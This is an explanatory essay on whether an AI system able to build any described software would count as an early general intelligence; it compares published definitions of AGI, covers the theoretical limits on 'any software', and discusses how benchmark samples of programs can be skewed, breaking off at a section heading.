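# Proto-AGI and the software test: would a system that can build any software from instructions count as an early general intelligence?

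## The question and the terms it needs

Proto-AGI is an informal name for the earliest AI systems that would count as generally intelligent, however limited. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed standard for what a system must do to count as proto-AGI. One informal proposal, the software test, is that a system counts if it can build a working version of any program a person describes.

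Suppose a system passes the software test. A dentist can describe a booking app and a physicist can describe a plasma simulation, and each gets software that works. Is the system an early general intelligence, or a very good narrow tool, as a calculator is for arithmetic?

People already disagree about whether systems that fall well short of building "any software" count as early general intelligence. The forum essay *AGI is Here*, whose author writes code with AI models every day, calls these models "minimum viable AGI" and says they take on more work than a junior engineer could. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. That September, the consultancy Forrester classified OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), using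 a definition it had published 13 months earlier. A programmer's experience of handing over code to a model is good evidence about the model's coding, but people dispute whether it is evidence about anything wider.

### Narrow and general

A narrow AI system is competent at only one task or one family of tasks. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, contrasts AGI with two standard examples of narrow AI: systems that play chess and systems that fold proteins. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not have played draughts.

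Deep Blue also contributed to the rise of the term AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative way to divide colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time. She adds that some of the "narrow" projects later helped advance the whole field.

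The definition of AGI has also narrowed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and according to Mitchell the common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The software test suits that last definition far better than Minsky's, which included physical work, because a system that can write any program can arguably do most of what a person can do at a computer.

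Language models made the line between narrow and general systems hard to draw. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to the protein-folding model AlphaFold, each made for a single purpose. Sloan grants that language models were also trained for a purpose, but says the training opened up a vast range of other uses. A model that learned to continue text could also translate, summarise and write code.

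However, a system can write code and still be narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev discovered more efficient algorithms for tasks such as sorting, and programmers now use them in real software, according to another Scientific American article. But AlphaDev cannot do anything with a dentist's description of a booking system. If the software test measures generality, it does so because it requires the system to build "any" software from "instructions". A developer cannot prepare for just one kind of program, and the instructions may come from a person who does not know how to phrase the request.

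### Specifications, tests, agents and horizons

A specification states what a program must do. It can range from a one-line request to a complete formal description. If a village library wants software for its loans, "Keep track of who has which book" is a specification, and so is a forty-page document that settles how often a reader may renew and what happens to the record when a book is damaged. Whoever builds from the one-line version has to make all those decisions alone or ask the library.

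An acceptance test is a check, fixed in advance, of whether the delivered software meets its specification. For the library, someone could enter 200 loans, move the clock forward three weeks and compare the program's list of overdue books with a list the librarian made by hand. If the lists match, the program passes. It could still have faults that the test doesn't cover, such as losing every record on the first of January.

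The shorter the specification, the more the system has to guess. Marc Brockschmidt, a researcher at Microsoft Research, told Communications of the ACM that natural language and worked examples are both "a very weak way of specifying what behavior you want". Some builders of AI tools try to address this before any code is written. An engineering essay from Microsoft describes a software "foundry" that treats the specification as the product. Before building anything, the foundry shows the user what follows from the stated goals, and the user has to agree. A person therefore still does a good part of the specifying, which matters when judging how much the machine did.

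The foundry runs on a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to write, run and correct code over many steps. An ordinary chatbot can write a loan program and stop there. A coding agent also runs the program, and if it gets an error because the table of loans has no date column, it adds the column and runs the program again. The main difference is that the agent can detect its mistakes, which is why it can attempt much larger jobs.

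The Microsoft essay uses the word "radius" for the range of problems that a given model can solve independently, and the foundry cuts big problems into pieces of that size. A time horizon measures something similar. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If a model finishes half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because it has to succeed more often and longer tasks are generally harder. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. A 50% horizon of four hours also doesn't mean that the model can reliably do any four-hour job, because it fails half the test tasks of that length, and those tasks may be tidier than the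 job in question.

### Why software

Building software is an appealing test of general intelligence, first because so many fields use software. Hospitals, banks, farms and physics laboratories all run on programs, and a program for a field usually contains some of that field's knowledge. Payroll software contains tax rules, for example, and a plasma simulation contains physics. Requiring a system to build *any* software therefore seems to test for some competence in nearly every field through a single kind of task.

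The software test's other attraction is that its results are easier to check. Minsky's machine was also supposed to tell a joke, and someone would have had to decide whether it was funny. The "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, so every trial needs a robot and someone willing to let it into their home. Evaluators can run a program a thousand times for very little money, and two people who disagree about the result can both try it.

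Developers can easily train a model against the same automatic checks that evaluators use to score it, so the model may become better at programming than at work that can't be checked automatically. A high programming score would then be weaker evidence of general ability. This doesn't make software a bad choice of test, but the ease of checking it is not a reason to think that the result generalises.

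### From automatic programming to coding agents

People have wanted machines to write programs for about as long as there has been programming. In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant roughly what programmers now call compiling. IBM's Fortran, released in 1957, translated statements that looked like algebra into machine instructions. Programmers still had to say exactly what they wanted, but they could do so in a more comfortable language.

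By the 1980s the ambition had grown. "Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects", a 1988 article by Charles Rich and Richard C. Waters, includes a "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, which Aalto University's course materials *Automated Software Engineering* reproduce. According to that description, programming will end. The user, who needs to know only the field of application, will write a brief requirement, and the system, which needs only programming knowledge, will return an efficient program that satisfies it.

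The myth Rich and Waters described is nearly the same as the software test, and it also suggests what a pass would mean. In the cocktail-party version, the machine knows only about programming. Such a machine would be a narrow tool, because all the knowledge of libraries and dentistry stays with the user. But a brief requirement leaves gaps, and the builder of a library system needs to know how libraries work to fill them sensibly. The user could fill the gaps, but then the requirement would no longer be brief. A machine that filled them in every field where people want software would have to know much more than programming. A good part of the case for treating the software test as a test of general intelligence depends on whether the user or the machine fills the gaps.

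For a long time researchers could avoid the choice by working on small, tightly defined problems, whose specifications have few gaps. Brockschmidt told Communications of the ACM that program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a description of the behaviour someone wants, succeeded on such problems. He attributed the difficulty of larger problems to specification, because the computer has to find out what the programmer wants.

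Language models offered another approach. In August 2021 OpenAI released an improved version of Codex, a descendant of its text-generating model GPT-3, to outside developers. Codex turned instructions in conversational language into working code. The news report behind Slashdot's *OpenAI's Codex Turns Written Language Into Computer Code* anticipated that ordinary people would code without learning how, the same prospect as in the 1988 cocktail party. The advance probably came from training on a vast amount of human writing, from which a model learns something about libraries and dentistry as well as the syntax of programming languages. It can then fill a gap with a plausible guess, whereas older synthesis systems lacked the knowledge to do so. Coding agents later added a loop of running and correcting the code, so they can fix a wrong guess if the run exposes it.

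### Where the test comes from

The term "proto-AGI" has a history separate from the software test. The GPT-3-era essay *Building AGI Using Language Models* suggested that a proto-AGI might be built by using a language model's internal picture of the world. It reasoned that natural language encodes information about the whole world, whereas a Go program represents only its board. The essay gave programming no special role. In a 2022 forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, posters used "proto-AGI" and "first generation AGI" side by side and debated what the models of the day lacked, such as long-term memory and a sense of time. A participant in a later thread, *Can LLMs produce AGI?*, thought that proto-AGI had arguably already arrived, and reserved "true AGI" for something with a sense of self.

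A few sources do apply the term "proto-AGI" to systems that write code. In June 2024 Anton Osika published a tiny repository under the name "proto_agi". *A maximally general LLM agent* (Osika, 2024) describes an agent that executes whatever code its language model writes, and warns readers not to run it because it can wreck their computers. The idea is that code gives the agent a way to do almost anything, but Osika sets no standard that the agent has to meet. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, comes nearer to the software test in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post from the summer of 2026 that applies "proto-AGIs" to current systems built around coding agents. But he wants to test these systems in about ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a social laboratory, and only one of them is a world of software repositories.

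The software test has no known author and circulates informally. The closest published proposal is a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022. One of its five tasks is to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a natural-language description or from conversation with a non-expert (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Under the terms that The Next Web (2022) reprinted, a system must complete at least three of the five tasks to count as AGI.

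### Three questions in one

Whether a system that can build any software would be a proto-AGI depends on three questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones. The first is what proto-AGI requires, which is partly a choice about how to use the word. The second is whether any system has the ability, which is a matter of writing a fair test and checking the programs. The third is whether the ability is enough, so that a system which builds all this software would also cope with work that isn't software. One person can think coding agents are close to passing the test but deny that a pass means much, while another expects a pass to take decades but would consider it decisive. Evidence that changes one person's mind may not affect the other's.

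The word "any" makes the last of the three harder than it looks, because if an AGI is a program, "any software" taken literally includes an AGI. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) starts from the view that if people can write AGIs, and AGIs are at least as smart as people, then AGIs should be able to write AGIs. A program that prints programs shows only that it can write programs. A program that prints program-printing programs is one level higher, but adding more levels of this kind never amounts to writing AGIs. The paper therefore uses a self-referential definition, the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when all its outputs do. This is a simplified mathematical model of AGI and could not be used as a practical test, but it shows that writing programs and writing an AGI are separate abilities, and that more of the first does not automatically give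 the second.

Taken literally, "any software" includes an AGI, and people have tried to have coding agents build one. Goertzel reports that many of the people he talked to at the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco were having groups of agents download stacks of research papers and try to turn them into an AGI. He sees the seeds of a workable approach in this, but thinks that tuning dozens of blindly combined components at once becomes intractable, because a component that works in a small test is a long way from one that works at scale. No human programmer can build an AGI on request either, so every person would fail a test that required it. A usable test has to exclude AGI and cover only software that people know how to build. Its defenders then have to argue that the ability to build such software indicates general intelligence.

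## Choosing a definition of proto-AGI

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, then said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test. The day after the launch, the education writer Stefan Bauschard called Astra "Proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). He chose the term because he saw a major advance in computer use and rapid learning but no human-level competence across the full range of real life.

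Bauschard uses "proto-AGI" for a system that falls just short of AGI. Others use it for the first systems that reach AGI, even if they are weak or uneven. Someone who claims that a machine able to build any software would be a proto-AGI could mean either, and showing that a machine has reached AGI takes much more evidence than showing that it is close. The published definitions also differ on how many kinds of task the system must do, whether it must keep learning, how independently it must work and whether it needs a body.

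### Ban's ladder

Yuli Ban, a member of a futurist web forum, proposed five levels of AI in *Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) to allow for systems between narrow and general. "Weak narrow AI", such as a pocket calculator, does one thing and improves only if a programmer changes it. "Strong narrow AI", such as Apple's assistant Siri, can learn, but only within its own field. "Weak general AI" can learn a wide range of things, including some that nobody programmed it to learn. "Strong general AI" is as capable as a healthy human being, and "super AI" is more capable than any human.

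Weak general AI is the level closest to proto-AGI. It doesn't have to be very clever, and Ban compares it to a worm or a mouse, though it may beat people at particular tasks. But it must carry learning over from one task to another. Suppose an assistant works out how to bake a cake and is then asked for brownies. It is weakly general if it reuses what it learned about cakes, and still narrow if it has to learn everything again. Weak general AI therefore needs memory, and Ban thought that DeepMind's systems had reached this level only a couple of months earlier, when they gained a form of it.

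In principle, anyone can apply this standard by teaching a system one task and checking whether that gives it a head start on a related one. The cake example is no longer a good test, because today's chatbots have read many recipes for both cakes and brownies. A chatbot that can write both hasn't shown that it used what it learned from one to make the other. A fair test would need two related tasks that are both missing from the training data, and someone would have to decide how similar the tasks should be.

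Around 2020, Ban proposed a category between narrow and general AI called "artificial expert intelligence", for systems that are general within one field. DeepMind's MuZero had mastered more than 50 games, though as far as Ban knew it needed retraining for each. OpenAI's GPT-2 generated only text, but text includes stories, music notation and chess moves. Ban refused to call these systems proto-AGI because he thought the term implied that more computing power and more tasks would be enough to reach AGI. He saw the architecture as the main obstacle. He also warned of an "AGI fallacy", the assumption that an impressive new feat will be impossible until AGI exists.

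Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed another intermediate category, "artificial capable intelligence". To pass his test, a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Unlike Ban's category, Suleyman's requires a system to finish long, complicated tasks in the open world.

### General capability and general function

Early in 2026 Ban accepted the word "proto-AGI", but for something much stronger than the weak general AI of his ladder. He now separates general capability, which is the ability to do many kinds of task, from general function, which also requires dealing with tasks and situations that nobody prepared the system for.

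Ban's example of the difference is Gato, a model that DeepMind released in 2022. Its single network could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Ban thinks Gato came closer to proto-AGI than most of today's leading models do, but he still doesn't count it. Gato could not keep learning new kinds of input and output, and Ban saw no sign that it had the coherent picture of the world it would need for abstract reasoning. It had general capability within a narrow function, so its ability to do those 604 tasks is little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

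Ban illustrates general function with a robot arm that picks widgets off a factory conveyor belt. If a widget falls and rolls under a table, a scripted robot stops with an error or keeps grabbing at the air. A system with general function notices the loss, works out where the widget went and makes a new plan to fetch it. Supermarkets already divide work this way. The scanner reads clean barcodes, and the clerk handles problems such as a crushed tomato or an angry customer.

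Ban expects people to call the first systems with general function proto-AGI, "first-gen AGI" or "weak AGI". They should be able to do every task in every job, even if the law keeps them out of half of those jobs. He doesn't require consciousness, but he does require that the system work without a person standing by to correct it, so he doesn't count coding models that need someone to point out their mistakes. Coding agents now find and fix many of their own errors, so a defender of Ban's standard would have to say which errors still matter.

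The emphasis on recovery is the best part of this definition, since much of what people still do in heavily automated work is handle exceptions. But "every task in every job" is an odd requirement for something called "proto", because a machine that met it would be more capable than a full AGI as most people imagine it. No human can do every job, and many jobs are physical.

Ban also thinks the change will be sudden. He compares it to helium, which bubbles as it cools and then, at a particular temperature, becomes a superfluid that flows without friction. If he is right, rising scores on capability tests are a poor guide to how close general function is. The comparison explains his view well, but it isn't evidence that intelligence behaves the same way.

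### "Sparks" of AGI

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which called OpenAI's GPT-4 an early, incomplete version of an AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their evidence as GPT-4's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. No earlier program had handled this range of problems so well, and the claim gave people a concrete picture of what an early AGI might look like.

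In the argument that followed, people largely agreed about how GPT-4 behaved but disagreed about whether that behaviour counted as general intelligence, according to Aguilera Briones (2026) in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. More examples could not settle this, because the Microsoft team had presented impressive cases but no threshold that a weaker model would fail to meet. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by then. This doesn't make the team's claim false, but it is a good reason to want a standard that outsiders can apply for themselves.

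### Google DeepMind's levels

Later in 2023, a group at Google DeepMind published at least the outline of such a standard. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that level. The scales form a grid, with examples that date from 2023.

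| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
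| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

On the grid, Deep Blue can outrank ChatGPT on performance and still be narrow. The grid also offers two candidates for proto-AGI. A system is "Emerging AGI" if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, about as well as someone with no training in them. It is "Competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. From the Competent level up, evaluators compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. They compare its English writing with that of literate, fluent English speakers, and by the same rule they would compare its programs with those of programmers.

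The gap between these two levels is large. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics. They rated the models Emerging AGI overall because the rating depends on performance at most tasks. They thought Competent AGI was the closest match to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. OpenAI's charter is more demanding, describing AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at Virtuoso.

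Several of their other choices matter for the software test. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a machine isn't marked down for writing programs in a way no human would. They require only that a system be able to do the tasks, not that anyone has deployed it. It doesn't need to control a robot. They do require what they call metacognitive skills, which include learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. Asking for help matters in software because a developer who never asks what the customer meant will often build the wrong thing.

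Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater capability makes more independence possible but doesn't require it. A hospital could use a Competent AGI only as a consultant, and the system would still be a Competent AGI.

The framework has no list of tasks, a serious gap that Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that a system would need to pass a very high percentage of any future test, though probably not all of it, since no person is good at everything either. Without a task list or a set percentage, two people could accept the whole framework and still disagree about whether a model from 2026 is Competent. It is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because that takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system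 can't.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, who proposed the bet with Elon Musk. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones.

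The score is the sum of points for ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10, and a total of 100 means AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adaptation, while GPT-4 earned none.

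| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

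The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities that depend most on text, but 28 of the remaining 70. Both models score zero for storing new long-term memories. They could not, for instance, recall an address the user had mentioned earlier in the day or keep to a format they had learned that week.

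Adding up the scores hides this kind of failure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, which would be a form of amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Taken literally, that comparison suggests using the lowest score instead of the sum, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. The equal weights are also a choice, as they acknowledge, so a two-point difference between models shouldn't be treated as decisive. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

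The definition has no separate score for programming. Writing software draws on reasoning, memory and reading, but a model that became a much better programmer and improved at nothing else would gain no points. The definition also leaves out movement and touch, although it requires sight and hearing. The paper distinguishes AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Ban's proto-AGI is closer to Replacement AI than to the paper's AGI.

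In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appears to be no published score for any model released in 2026. The figure of 57 describes a system from August 2025, so we can infer very little from it about GPT-6 Astra, and it is out of date as a measure of the current distance to AGI. Outsiders could in principle produce a new score by grading the tasks by hand, but two graders might not agree on every item.

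### Comparing a whole system with people

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks score, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Like the Hendrycks score, it divides cognition into ten parts, but the parts are different and include attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition as separate categories.

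Their procedure starts with private tasks that the developers have not seen and an independent party has checked. A large sample of adults does the same tasks as the system, under the same conditions and with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has at least finished secondary school. Evaluators report the percentage of these people that the system beats on each of the ten parts. A system below the median on even one part would probably struggle with some real work.

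This comparison group is easier to beat than the one in the levels framework. A program better than most school-leavers could write may still be worse than an ordinary programmer's. But a system has to meet the standard on every part, however strong it is in the others. Nobody can apply the procedure in full yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the profiles they publish are of imaginary systems.

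Burnell and colleagues also say that evaluators should test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe external search and long context windows, which let a model reread a lot of text at once, as "capability contortions" that cover up poor memory. Suppose a coding agent keeps a file of notes about a customer's preferences and reads it every morning. Burnell and colleagues would presumably test the agent with its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might still mark it as lacking memory, since the underlying model has learned nothing.

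A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to discover the goal and the rules without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Testing the whole system seems right for learning what a customer can get done, but the report then has to name the tools as well as the model.

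ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, has said that even saturating it is not proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's reason is that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

### Minimum viable AGI

*AGI is Here* calls the models its author codes with "minimum viable AGI". The phrase is adapted from the business term "minimum viable product", which means the earliest version of a product that customers can use. By analogy, a minimum viable AGI is general enough to be useful and counts as AGI despite its faults.

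In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a more developed case for a low bar for AGI. They argued that the leading language models were already AGIs, because generality is the property that matters. The models could discuss a huge range of topics, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than one medium and pick up a new task from a few examples. A person who did all this badly would still count as generally intelligent, so it seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

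Morris and colleagues reply that generality has to come with performance. If a model can write code and do mathematics but often makes mistakes, they don't yet consider it general enough. They class the position of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig as Emerging AGI, a category that recognizes breadth without implying much competence.

The low bar does fit the "proto" in proto-AGI, since early aeroplanes flew even though they were very poor. However, whether a system is "viable" depends on who is using it. A programmer can run the code, spot the mistake and ask again, so a fairly unreliable model is viable for programming. A nurse who asks about a dose can't safely test the answer on a patient. A definition that programmers arrived at by using models for programming may reflect how easily mistakes can be fixed in their own work.

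### The case for dropping the term

Some people would rather stop talking about AGI altogether. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 when Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the group had already rejected "Real AI". Because Legg was suggesting a book title, the term didn't need to specify which systems would qualify.

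Aguilera Briones tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found the claim acceptable under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels, psychological testing or the ability to learn new skills. He could not judge it under economic definitions without data on how much labour the systems replaced. He did all the scoring himself and says others need to repeat it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 might also change the verdict on learning. But his basic finding, that the verdict depends on the definition, is hard to dispute because the definitions measure different things.

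He doubts that better evidence will end the disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people never stop disputing certain words, such as those of politics and art, because these words express approval as well as describe things. "Intelligence" seems to be partly like this. Calling a machine generally intelligent gives it a kind of rank, so people can agree on every test result and still refuse to call it that.

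Commercial interests make it harder to settle on a definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. At the Astra launch, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he answered that the word was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for its mission. If AGI has no contractual consequences and no agreed test, a company can announce it with little risk.

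One alternative is to name the ability that matters and not mention AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several such abilities that could arrive before or after AGI, such as "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without human input. A company that only wants software can ask whether a system builds it properly. This approach works well for most practical decisions, but it doesn't help with the software test, because the point of the test is to infer something wider from the ability to build software, and that wider thing needs a name. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus also have to write out a definition before anyone can predict a date.

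### Which definition to use

The most useful definition for judging the software test is one that doesn't settle the answer in advance. Emerging AGI and minimum viable AGI both settle it. Language models met the Emerging standard in 2023, when they were nowhere near building whatever software someone might describe, so passing the test would add no evidence that a system meets that standard. Ban's 2026 standard rules out a yes from the start, because it requires a system to do every job, and a machine with no body can't do that however good its programs are.

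Defining proto-AGI as Competent AGI leaves the question open, because a system that can build any software might or might not match the median skilled adult at most other cognitive work, and evaluators could test whether it does. This is a strict reading of "proto", since Morris and colleagues regard this level as close to what people have usually meant by AGI. But the first system to reach it could still be mediocre at many tasks and poor at some, which is limited enough to fit the word. An ability profile in the style of Hendrycks or Burnell would also be useful, because an average over thousands of tasks could hide a missing long-term memory.

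Whoever makes the claim should choose the definition before seeing the results. The main options make these demands:

| Definition | Breadth | Learning | Autonomy | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak general AI (Ban, 2017) | Many kinds of task, some below human level | Must remember earlier learning and apply it to related tasks | No level set | Not required |
| General function (Ban, 2026) | Every task in every job | Must cope with situations outside its training | Must recover from errors without a person | Required where the job is physical |
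| "Sparks" (Microsoft, 2023) | New problems in several fields | No lasting learning required | No level set | Not required |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Wide range of cognitive tasks, at about an unskilled person's level | Must learn new skills | Separate scale | Not required |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks, at the median skilled adult's level or above | Must learn new skills | Separate scale | Not required |
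| AGI score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | All ten abilities, at a well-educated adult's level | Must store new long-term memories | Not scored, apart from planning | Not required |
| Above the median on all ten parts (Burnell and colleagues) | Every part of cognition, compared with adults who finished secondary school | Learning is one of the ten parts | No level set | Movement counts as one kind of output |
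| Minimum viable AGI | Enough kinds of work to be useful | No level set | A person may check and correct it | Not required |

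## Writing a test for "any software from instructions"

After choosing a definition of proto-AGI, a tester still has to turn the software test into a procedure. They must decide which programs count as "any software", what the instructions contain, what the system may use while it builds, and how good the results have to be. Each choice can change the verdict, so they should make them all before the system starts work.

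### What "any" can mean

Some programs a customer could ask for can't exist. One example is a checker that always determines correctly, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it.

For the proof, assume that someone delivers the checker. A programmer then writes a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if run on its own text. If the checker predicts that it would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker predicts that it would run forever, Contrary stops. When the programmer runs Contrary on its own text, Contrary does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program and doesn't meet the customer's requirements.

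Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no tool can always tell whether a given program has it. Calculating income tax correctly is one such property. A tool that could always detect it could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do in every case. To find out whether some program P stops, a programmer would write a new program that first runs P and then calculates the tax correctly. The new program produces the right tax only if P stops, so the tool's answer for the new program would also show whether P stops.

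So no system or person can build literally "any software", and failing to deliver a perfect halting checker is not evidence about a system's intelligence. A request for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" would be fair, because programmers do build useful ones. Rice's theorem also means that the people running the test can't have an automatic marker that gives the right verdict on every program a system might deliver. They can still prove that a particular program is correct, or run it on many inputs.

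"Any" therefore has to mean any program that a competent human team could build. This excludes programs that nobody knows how to write, such as an AGI, and requests that contradict themselves. The test also has to specify the team's size and deadline, because three programmers with three months can't build a modern operating system that thousands could build in twenty years.

Working hours can be a misleading measure of a large project's size. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) argues that a month of programming usually splits into parts that several people can do at once, whereas an hour of debugging doesn't. A project that would take one person a year may consist mostly of jobs that take a few weeks each. The essay therefore passes on a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Dividing up the work is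 hard too, and the essay's guess is that doing it cleanly for a six-month project might take two months. A test could reasonably record both the working hours and the shortest calendar time.

### Drawing the sample

Evaluators can't test every program that a team could build, so they need a sample, and a convenient sample can be skewed. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 programs from public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median has 8,635 and the largest has about 2.7 million.

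The programs vary much less in kind. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same 200 programs, describes them all as command-line programs, which people operate by typing commands. Developers wrote 198 of them in Rust, Go, C or C++. A dentist's booking app, by contrast, has screens, handles several users at once and sends reminders. Even if a system rebuilt all 200 programs perfectly, we wouldn't know whether it could build the booking app.

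An average score can also hide failure on the hardest programs. *SpecFirst* counts 28 easy programs in the set, 143 medium ones and 29 hard ones. A system that failed every hard program and built all the others would still score 85.5%, though it would not meet the standard of "any software".

Public code also leaves out most of the software that organisations write for themselves, such as a hospital's rota system. In addition, models have often seen public code in training. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose well-known software for the first 11 of their 17 projects, and they say scores on those projects are probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar ones.

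It is better to divide software by kind and size, decide how many projects to take from each group, and then choose at random within each group. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, partly does this. Its 25 programs come from several areas of computing, including bioinformatics, cryptography and compression, and are classed as small, medium or large. Three are private.

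The test requests should come from people who want software. Evaluators could ask librarians, farmers and physicists what they need, have experienced programmers estimate the work, and pick projects at random once the system's developers can no longer change it. Each kind of program should get equal weight, however rare, because the claim is about *any* software. A single example, such as the payment-processing website in one survey of AI researchers, can't support that claim.

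### Who fills the gaps in the instructions

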